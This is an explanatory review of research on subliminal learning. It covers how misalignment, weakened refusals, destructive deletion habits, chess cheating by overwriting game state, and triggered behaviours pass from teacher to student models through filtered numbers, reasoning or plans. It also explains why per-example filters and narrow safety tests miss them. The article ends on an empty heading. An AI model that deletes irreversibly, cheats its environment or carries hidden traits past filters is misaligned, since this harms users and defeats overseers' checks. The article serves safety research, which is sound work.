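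The owl experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. In its instructions, the researchers told the teacher that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences. The filter discarded 23% to 38% of them, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest, which used only 16 characters (digits, spaces and basic punctuation). The student trained on these ten times, then answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal, 200 times each. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

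Training on numbers alone did not cause this shift. Students of a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable change, and students of teachers that preferred other animals named the owl no more often than before. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other animals and five trees, and all ten students, including the owl teacher's, moved towards their teacher's choice. The researchers had picked these ten partly on the basis of trial runs, which could make the effect look stronger than it is, but a test with 15 animals chosen by a fixed rule gave similar results.

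Open models were less consistent. Qwen2.5-7B picked up a preference for cats, penguins or phoenixes, but showed little or no effect for most animals. Students made from Gemma 3 4B named the target animal 31% more often on average, in relative terms. After training on ordinary numbers, the rate fell by 8%.

The student might simply have become more likely to write the word "owl". A reader who repeated the experiment reported some sign of this in the comments under the researchers' *Subliminal Learning* post. When asked for its *least* favourite animal, the student said "owl" about 1% of the time, while the original model almost never did. That is still far below the 60% for its favourite animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this more carefully in small open models and found that the shift was much stronger on questions about preferences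 than in unrelated contexts.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether the numbers contain some reference to owls that people miss, which a capable model should be able to find. A model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 nano came to favour the animal only when it was trained on the data, not when the examples were put in its prompt, even the whole dataset at once.

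It is less clear which patterns in the numbers matter. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so their order seems to matter in that model. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, their Pythia models (a family of small research models) still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. Four OLMo models showed only 5% to 36%.

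### A misaligned teacher

A liking for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues also tested a teacher with bad values. They created it through emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example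 for a security lesson. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code. Another hypothesis is that one set of internal features drives many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening it for one task strengthens it for all.

Emergent misalignment is different from losing the tendency to refuse. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a low attack success rate would not rule out emergent misalignment.

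Betley and colleagues had also trained GPT-4o on number lists written by a copy of the model that was instructed to be evil, and this too produced misaligned answers. But the lists contained many numbers such as 666 and 911, whose associations might explain the result. Cloud and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation. Their teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code, with no instruction to be evil when it wrote its numbers. They asked two language models to suggest numbers with bad associations, and deleted every sequence that contained any of the resulting 34, which included 666, 911 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder).

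The students were copies of the original GPT-4.1. Each student gave 200 answers to each of eight neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model judged the answers. Students of the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. The rate was below 1% for students of two control teachers, one fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested, and zero for GPT-4.1 itself. The misaligned teacher's students also made false statements slightly more often (an increase of 2%) on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

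The 10% is probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the questions also asked for about nine more words, one per line. The researchers found that this format, which more closely resembles the number tasks, strengthened the effect.

Developers train on a model's reasoning far more often than on random numbers, so the team had the same teachers solve GSM8K mathematics problems with written working. They deleted every wrong answer, then had GPT-4.1 score the rest for alignment and deleted any that fell below a strict threshold. This removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the controls. About 8% of its student's answers to the neutral questions were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity. The figure was less than 1% for students of the control teachers.

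The reasoning experiment is more realistic than the numbers experiment, but it is weaker evidence that the signal was invisible. Written reasoning can express almost anything, and the judge was poor at telling the misaligned teacher's solutions from an aligned teacher's. But the researchers read a random sample of the lowest-scoring solutions that had passed the filter and saw nothing wrong. One published sample starts with a variable name in the style of computer code, probably because the teacher had trained on code. The control teachers had also trained on code, so this can't explain the misalignment.

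The team used code as training material only when testing preferences for animals and trees. Teachers with a favourite animal or tree wrote short Python programs without comments, and a filter removed any program that referred to the favourite, even subtly. The students still moved towards their teachers' preferences. The experiments show misalignment passing through numbers and reasoning, but the team did not test whether it also passes through code.

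### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this might happen. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step to reduce some loss $L_T$, for instance a loss that rewards naming owls:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

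Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the model's outputs on an input $x$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of their derivatives, which gives the change in each output when each weight changes slightly. For small $\varepsilon$, the teacher's outputs are

$$f_{\theta_T}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \varepsilon\,J(x)\,\Delta_T.$$

Now the student takes one step to imitate these outputs on any inputs at all. If its loss is half the squared error, its step is proportional to

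$$\Delta_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top\big(f_{\theta_T}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)\big] \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T.$$

To see whether the student moved with the teacher or against it, take the inner product of the two changes:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\|J(x)\,\Delta_T\big\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is an average squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for any of the inputs. Otherwise, a small enough student step of size $\alpha$ also lowers the teacher's loss, by about $\alpha\,\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T$. This holds for any inputs, including numbers or noise. With cross-entropy in place of squared error, the squared length becomes a variance, which also can't be negative.

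The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If the student started from other weights, the difference between its outputs and the teacher's would come mostly from their different starting weights and very little from the teacher's small change. To a first approximation, the student would take the same training step whether or not the teacher had been trained to favour owls.

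The theorem guarantees that the student improves on the loss that trained the teacher, but not that it copies the teacher on every input. Consider a model with two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose the teacher's change is $(3, 1)$ and the student sees only the input $(1, -2)$. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the teacher's output on that input rises by $3 - 2 = 1$, so the student's step is $(1, -2)$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is $3 - 2 = 1$, which is positive, as the theorem guarantees. But on the input $(0, 1)$, the teacher's output rises while the student's falls.

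This matters for the misaligned teacher, whose training loss rewarded insecure code. The theorem predicts only that its student will be more inclined to write insecure code. The teacher's hostile answers were a side effect of its training. Experiments found hostile answers in the student too, but the proof does not cover that result.

Actual training departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways too. The owl teacher in the main experiment got its preference from a prompt, not from a change to its weights, although Cloud and colleagues got similar results with fine-tuned teachers. The students took many training steps and learned from filtered samples of text, not from the teacher's full outputs. In the discussion under the 2025 post, a reader objected that the theorem allows the student's weights to move almost at right angles to the teacher's, in which case very little would transfer.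 The researchers agreed that the theorem was fairly limited and said they would not have predicted their results from it alone. It does explain why the starting weights matter, which is harder to see from the experiments.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a much smaller network and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units, ten outputs for the digits and 50 extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started with the weights the teacher had before training and learned to copy only the teacher's 50 extra outputs, on images of random noise.

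The student was trained without any digits or labels, but could recognise digits with high accuracy. With enough extra outputs, its accuracy came close to the teacher's. A plausible reason is that all the outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Training the teacher changed those layers, which also changed its extra outputs. The student could match these outputs only by changing its own hidden layers in a similar way.

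Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used this network to test whether the theorem's single-step result carries over to a full training run. With only three extra outputs, their students averaged 55% accuracy over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. They compared each imitation step with the step that would have most improved digit recognition. The two were positively aligned 78% of the time, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, which means they were almost perpendicular.

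This tiny overlap was enough to cause the learning. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each training step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still copied the extra outputs equally well. A milder remedy, which penalised the student early in training for moving its extra outputs away from their original values, left accuracy at 49%. Removing the overlap is hard in practice because the developer must know which trait to block and be able to measure it.

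This account may be incomplete for language models, which are far larger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, traces the effect mainly to a direction that the student learns to add to its activations.

### Different starting weights

If a shared starting point is essential, a teacher's numbers should not affect a student built from another base model. Cloud and colleagues tested every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, using only animals for which both models in a pair could pass a preference to copies of themselves. Students reliably picked up the preferences of teachers of their own type. The only different models that affected each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had the same starting point, according to an OpenAI developer. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably affect each other. The lack of reliable transfer between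 most types is also good evidence against the numbers containing hidden references to the animals, since such references should mean much the same to any capable model.

The 2025 summary said that the effect occurs only when the two models share a base. The Nature version widens this to models that are "behaviourally matched", because of a new result with the digit network. A student with its own random starting weights learned nothing useful from the teacher's extra outputs. But if the researchers first trained it to copy the extra outputs of the *untrained* teacher, it then picked up some digit recognition, reaching at most about 37% accuracy with three extra outputs. Whether the two networks had the same architecture made little difference. (DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, lists replications on Gemma as another addition.)

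That weakens the precaution of using different base models for the teacher and the student. Developers often train models on another model's outputs, and a student that has already imitated a teacher's base model may be similar enough to it for later traits to pass. So far, the evidence for this route comes from a toy network.

Tang and colleagues later varied what the teacher and student had in common, using 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia. The table shows the share of runs in which a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

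| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without them. The medians leave out runs that did not beat the controls, so the typical gain in the last two rows is even smaller than the medians show. Gains were occasionally large, however, and in one run the student gained 61 points from a teacher with which it shared neither property. Pretraining also moves a model far from its random starting weights, and the second row suggests that two models can drift apart during pretraining even from the same start.

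Ordinary prose may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes answers that Gemma 3 12B wrote when instructed to favour a subject such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. Even after heavy filtering to remove any mention of the subject, training on these answers gave Qwen3 and OLMo2 students the same preference. Prose can hint at an attitude without naming its object, so the students may have learned from subtle meaning that the filter missed rather than from patterns peculiar to one model.

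### What filtering can miss

Developers often have a model write training data and then delete the bad examples. In reasoning training, for instance, a model attempts many problems and learns from its successful attempts. If the model was misaligned when it wrote those solutions, checking that each one is correct and inoffensive may not make them safe to train on, since the misaligned teacher's maths solutions passed both checks and still changed its student.

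The theorem assumes that the student imitates the teacher's unaltered outputs, so it doesn't prove that filtering must fail. A filter that detected the relevant pattern could in principle remove it. But the filters in these experiments checked each example separately for visible signs of the trait. In the Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number, which can't be seen in a single example.

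Developers have also seen filters fail in practice. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting undesirable examples from Gemini's fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examined included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. It considers seven possible explanations, so subliminal learning is not necessarily the cause. Checking one dataset at a time can also mislead. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some harmful data had little effect until they added clean data.

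It therefore makes sense to test the teacher before it writes any data, and to record which models a student's data and weights came from, as Cloud and colleagues recommend. Using a teacher whose base model is unrelated to the student's lowers the risk but does not remove it. Tests of the student should also cover more than refusals, since a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse harmful requests.

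How much of a teacher's character can pass this way remains uncertain. Most of the traits in these experiments were simple preferences, although researchers have since tried to transfer weakened refusals and the habits of agents. Cloud and colleagues reported in the 2025 discussion that they could not transfer a wealth-seeking tendency, and guessed that a long password would not transfer either. They also found that students of a teacher with a preference for owls developed a stronger preference for other birds. The Nature paper leaves open whether fine-tuning on harmless data would reverse the effect.

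In principle, good traits should pass as easily as bad ones, so a safe teacher could make a student safer even through harmless answers. Many students lost refusals after training on such answers, but the theorem does not cover most of them, because they were smaller than their teachers or came from another model family and so did not share their teachers' starting weights.

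## Does hidden transfer reach refusals and the conduct of agents?

Hidden transfer can also affect a model's safety behaviour. In several experiments, students imitated a teacher on harmless tasks and then answered harmful requests more often, deleted more files or cheated more often at chess. The effects vary widely in size, and sometimes part of the change comes from distillation itself rather than the teacher's trait. Caution can apparently transfer in a similar way, although the evidence concerns the decisions of agents (models that act through tools), not refusals.

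### Teachers with weakened refusals

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's lost caution reaches its student. Their teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To weaken a teacher's refusals by a set amount, they added a negative multiple of its refusal direction $v$ to its activations $h$ as it wrote:

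$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

The researchers had each weakened teacher answer harmless prompts from a pool of 1,000, then used a form of LoRA to train a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. They then gave every model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

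They define a transfer ratio, which compares the student's loss of safety with the teacher's:

$$R = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means no loss of safety transferred, and a ratio of 1 means the student lost as much safety as the teacher did. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's ASR rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for the control student, so the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61.

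The table gives ASR in per cent. It leaves out the mildest setting, $\alpha = -0.05$, where the teachers changed too little for the ratio to mean much.

| $\alpha$ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 4 | 6 | | 1 | 2 | |
| −0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
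| −0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

Qwen's students became less safe at every step. Llama-2's students stayed close to the control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. Konig and colleagues interpret this as a threshold that depends on how strong the model's own safety training is.

The rise to 25% is too large to be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.5% to 34.3% and the control's from 0.6% to 7.0%. I'm less sure of the threshold, partly because 100 prompts are too few to distinguish an ASR of 5% from one of 2%. A little transfer could therefore have gone unnoticed at the milder settings. The teacher's ASR also doubled in the same step where the student's jumped.

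The researchers argue that the milder settings must have carried enough signal, because Qwen's students changed at the same values of $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ multiplies a vector whose length differs between models, so the same value does not produce an equally strong intervention in each.

The control students lost almost no safety, which rules out training on harmless answers as the sole cause. Two other explanations remain. The damage could come from disturbing the teacher's activations in general, since Konig and colleagues did not push any teacher along a random direction. It could also come from visible differences in the answers, which they filtered only for repetition and failed generations. A teacher with weak refusals might, for example, give fewer warnings even on harmless questions, and a student could learn that by ordinary imitation. So the experiment is good evidence that harmless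 prompts don't protect a student from a compromised teacher, but weaker evidence that the signal was hidden.

### An agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, did filter for the trait. Their initial evaluation, on 20 tasks, showed larger effects than the 100-task evaluation that replaced it. The main experiment has five steps.

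1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a file that contains exploit code. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "clean".
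4. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining plans.
5. The researchers gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could delete something but could also archive it, flag it or make a backup.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The researchers then built an environment that carried out the agent's tool calls for up to eight turns and let it look things up before acting. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original.

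Some of the student's deletions came from the teacher's terse style rather than its habit of deleting. The fine-tuned teacher wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words with a single tool call, while the original model wrote about 65 words and made three or four calls. A student that learns this style commits immediately to one action, which is sometimes a deletion and is then counted in a test of first actions.

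To measure this generic effect, Dang and colleagues trained a format-matched teacher on the same 150 tasks, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. They trained another control teacher on random harmless tasks. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Destructive first, single turn | Destructive first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
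| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

When the agents could investigate first, both control students behaved much like the original model on their first action. The deleting teacher's student was still 20 points above the format-matched student, and Dang and colleagues treat that gap as the effect of the trait.

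The format-matched control is not quite neutral, because its teacher learned to prefer reversible actions. Its student may have inherited that preference, which would exaggerate the gap. The preference may also explain why the format-matched student deleted less than half as often as the random-task student in the single-turn test. In the multi-turn test, the two control students hardly differed on their first action, so the 20-point estimate looks fairly sound.

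The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Three training runs that differed only in their random seeds produced students that chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of single-turn trials. All three rates are well above 1.2%, but they vary so widely that their average, 35.5%, is a poor summary. The researchers also had a language model audit the 1,200 filtered plans. It removed only one, which purged some records and which the keyword filter had missed. When the researchers retrained the 8.8% student without that plan, its rate rose to 27.8%, which is hard to explain except as noise.

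How often an agent chooses destruction first also depends on how many other tools it has. With only one neutral tool, the original model chose destruction first 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With ten neutral tools, the figures were 1.4% and 37.1%. When a prompt forbade destruction, the students in nearly every configuration broke the rule at most 3% of the time. The inherited habit appeared mostly when the instructions left the choice open, so a test with explicit prohibitions would have missed most of it.

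### Could the filter carry the signal?

In the three runs, the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of the deleting teacher's 400 plans. It kept at least 397 for each control teacher. The deleting teacher's students were more destructive when they were trained on fewer plans.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter may itself carry information about the teacher. If a teacher has a strong habit of deleting, it mentions deletion even on some harmless tasks. The filter then removes those tasks, so the teacher's habit affects which tasks remain in the data. An auditor who reads the remaining plans one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the pattern is in which tasks were removed.

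The evidence for this idea is thin. Across ten conditions, the correlation between plans kept and destructive choices was usually negative, but not significantly so. There could also be a simpler explanation, that a teacher with a stronger habit both loses more plans to the filter and influences its student more. Heavy filtering can't be necessary for the effect, because the filter kept most of the data for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, yet the students still chose destruction first in 33.1% and 22.8% of trials, compared with 3.8% and 6.6% for the original models. Training a control student on only the tasks that survived the deleting teacher's filter would test the idea directly.

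The visible content of the plans doesn't explain the effect either. On shared tasks, the deleting teacher's surviving plans used less consequential tools than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that only copied them should have become more careful.

Dang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in TerminalBench, where agents carry out longer tasks in a real command line. The teacher habitually used the command `chmod 777`, which lets every user read, change and run a file. The researchers replaced each such command in the training data with a stricter one. The student still chose the permissive setting first on 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, while the original model never did. Two cases from a single run could easily be chance, and the researchers don't base their claim on them.

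### Cheating at chess and habits with a trigger

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Beyond Owls*, again using number sequences as training data. They tested models in a chess environment where a model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the stored position of the pieces. They steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector that made it cheat. The steered model won 90.6% of its games and then wrote 100,000 lists of numbers.

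Three students, all copies of the original model, were trained on these lists to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Overall, the students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Their individual rates were 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%, from 64 games each.

Dubiński and colleagues also ran the control that Konig and colleagues lacked, steering other teachers with random vectors of the same strength. Those teachers' students cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so steering a teacher does not by itself produce students that cheat. This makes it more plausible that Konig and colleagues' students lost refusals because of the particular direction in which their teacher was steered, though cheating at chess is a different behaviour and the training data also differed.

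Behaviours that appear only after a trigger are harder to pass on, and they matter because an ordinary safety test may never include the trigger. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to act destructively only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and its students did not learn the behaviour. But the teacher itself acted destructively in between 18.4% and 64.4% of triggered trials, depending on the run, so the behaviour may not have transferred because the teacher had not learned it reliably.

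Dubiński and colleagues had more success with a harmless trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, but the training data it wrote contained only numbers. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and never on prompts without one. The researchers had made transfer easier by using the teacher's probabilities and by keeping only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher. Still, the result means that conditional behaviour can transfer through data that contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

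Developers may be able to block a trait during training if they can name it beforehand, which Kitkana and Arora's remedy also requires. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction that separates a model with the trait from a neutral one, and penalised the student whenever it moved outside a narrow band along that direction. For a student trained on number sequences, the penalty cut the rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%.

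### Does caution pass the same way?

If a dangerous habit can pass through harmless data, a developer might hope to pass on a safe one just as easily. Dang and colleagues' format-matched teacher appears to have done this. On 20 tasks where deletion was the correct response, its student chose a reversible action instead in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model.

However, the researchers point out that this may be ordinary imitation. Their filter removed destructive actions but left reversible ones, so the student could have trained on examples of its teacher archiving files and making backups. The result also isn't clearly an improvement in safety, because an agent that won't delete an account when policy requires it has a fault much like over-refusal.

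Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tried to repair misaligned models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, until 75.3% of its answers on the test prompts were misaligned. They then distilled the original, safe model into the misaligned one on 240 everyday prompts. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.4%, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 70.1% to 0.6%.

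The algebra behind Cloud and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect some repair. Let the safe teacher have weights $\theta_0$ and the damaged student $\theta_0 + \delta$, with $\delta$ small. On an input $x$ their outputs differ by about $J(x)\,\delta$, so a step of imitation under squared error is proportional to

$$\Delta_S \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\delta.$$

The direction back to the teacher is $-\delta$, and

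$$\Delta_S \cdot (-\delta) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\big\|J(x)\,\delta\big\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A small enough training step on any inputs where the models' outputs differ therefore moves the student's weights closer to the safe ones. This does not guarantee that any particular behaviour returns, and real fine-tuning makes larger changes than this approximation allows.

The experiment is poor evidence for hidden transfer, because the teacher's everyday answers were openly helpful and honest and covered the same kinds of request as the tests. Askin and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on good answers of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero. The original safety training was probably still largely intact beneath the misalignment and easy to bring back.

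In another test, the student trained on the same text that had misaligned it, but with the safe teacher's probabilities as the target. Llama's rate still fell to 3.3%. This shows how much the teacher matters compared with the text, although in this test the teacher was correcting harmful answers directly.

Misalignment transferred less completely than alignment did. When misaligned Llama teachers averaged 83.3% on the tests, students trained on filtered everyday answers scored between 57.6% and 71.5%, depending on the training method. Students trained on mathematics problems scored only between 24.5% and 31.8%. The original model scored 6.7%. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, we learn little from it about whether a safe teacher can help a student that never had such training.

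*Imprinting* comes closest to a clean test. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, such as whether to keep a system running when that means delaying a safety patch, teaching one version to avoid harm and the other to accept it. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered science and technical questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three had answered correctly, and trained students from three other models on the answers. The students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

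The students were tested on ManagerBench, where an agent has to choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Untrained | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
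| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The harm-avoiding teacher produced the most careful student in all three cases. Since the unmodified teacher's students also improved, the fairest measure of the added trait's effect is the difference between the last two columns, 7 to 13 points. When the researchers repeated the training with other seeds for Qwen and Granite, the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers' students remained, at 17 to 28 points.

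So a careful teacher can make a less careful student more careful through correct answers to science questions. But the students also became more reluctant to take the efficient option when only property was at risk. Qwen2.5-7B took it 93.5% of the time before learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 85.4% after, so some of what it learned was general caution. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost none.

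On-policy distillation helped even less. When the harm-avoiding teacher only scored Qwen2.5-7B's own answers, the student avoided harm 35.8% of the time, barely more than with no training. The harm-accepting teacher lowered the rate to 28.4%.

The Qwen student that became much more careful on ManagerBench also became less likely to refuse harmful requests on HarmBench, answering 22.0% of them compared with 12.5% before distillation. The students of the other two teachers answered nearly the same share, 20.5% and 21.0%. A developer who tested the first student on only one of these benchmarks would have missed either its greater care or its weaker refusals.

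Stronger refusals could still pass by the hidden route. The three teachers refused harmful requests about equally often, so the students had no difference to inherit. Konig and colleagues' design could test this with a positive $\alpha$ instead of a negative one, which would make the teacher refuse more than usual. The researchers would also need a student whose refusals are weak to begin with, and a filter that removes every refusal and warning from the teacher's answers.

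## When does hidden transfer fail?

Hidden transfer is fragile in open models. A preference that passes strongly through lists of numbers can disappear if the developer trains all of the student's weights, changes the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) or starts from a different base model. But a preference for owls survived, though weakened, through ten successive students. Ordinary prose can also carry traits between model families, which lists of numbers rarely do.

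### How the student is trained

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B at many LoRA ranks. A higher rank gives fine-tuning more parameters to adjust. As the rank rose, the effect grew, peaked and then faded. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used for their open models, while the preferences for owls, eagles and wolves peaked at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. So some preferences that had seemed not to transfer were probably just tested at the wrong rank.

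When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They suggest that a student can match its teacher's numbers either by learning how often each number appears or by moving towards the preference that shaped them, and that only some ranks favour the second. It remains unclear why the best rank differs between animals.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same failure under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Transfer also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It appeared with Adam, which scales each weight's step by the usual size of that weight's gradient. With plain gradient descent, the very large gradients of a few LoRA weights outweighed the small, steady push towards the trait. Those students fitted the numbers about as well as the others but did not acquire the preference.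 Another group got transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but the paper's researchers could not reproduce this.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the original OpenAI results. Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT-4.1 students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the method that service uses. If the service uses LoRA, the strong and consistent effects in those models may depend on a well-chosen rank. If it trains all the weights, those effects are not a "LoRA artifact". The phrase also doesn't fit the small digit network, which learned from its teacher's meaningless outputs without LoRA.

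Even with LoRA, results vary widely between runs. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but the steering-vector researchers did. Liu and colleagues, who developed the penalty on movement along a trait direction, found that their Llama students named the owl 17.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune.

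### A matching prompt

The system prompt can matter as much as the rank. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students, each with one of three system prompts, on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, then tested each student with all three prompts. The first was Qwen's default, which identifies the model as Qwen, the second identified it as ChatGPT, and the third was empty. The table shows the percentage of the time that students trained at rank 32 named the wolf.

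| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% with none. The 12.9% may reflect no transfer at all, even though the paper gives the original model's rate as 8.9%. The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same with no prompt, 13.0%, and models probably name wolves at different rates under different prompts anyway.

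The researchers then switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it on everywhere except there removed most of it. Training had tied the preference to a word that appeared in every example. With an empty prompt, training tied it to the chat template's markers instead, and without a template the preference disappeared.

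The choice of word also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing, the student named the wolf up to 75.8% of the time. With a prompt of meaningless sentences, the rate never exceeded 10.8%.

A trait that appears under one prompt will often not appear in other uses, but a safety test with the wrong prompt will miss it. It makes sense for developers to test a student with both the system prompt from its training and the one it will have in deployment.

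### Four explanations

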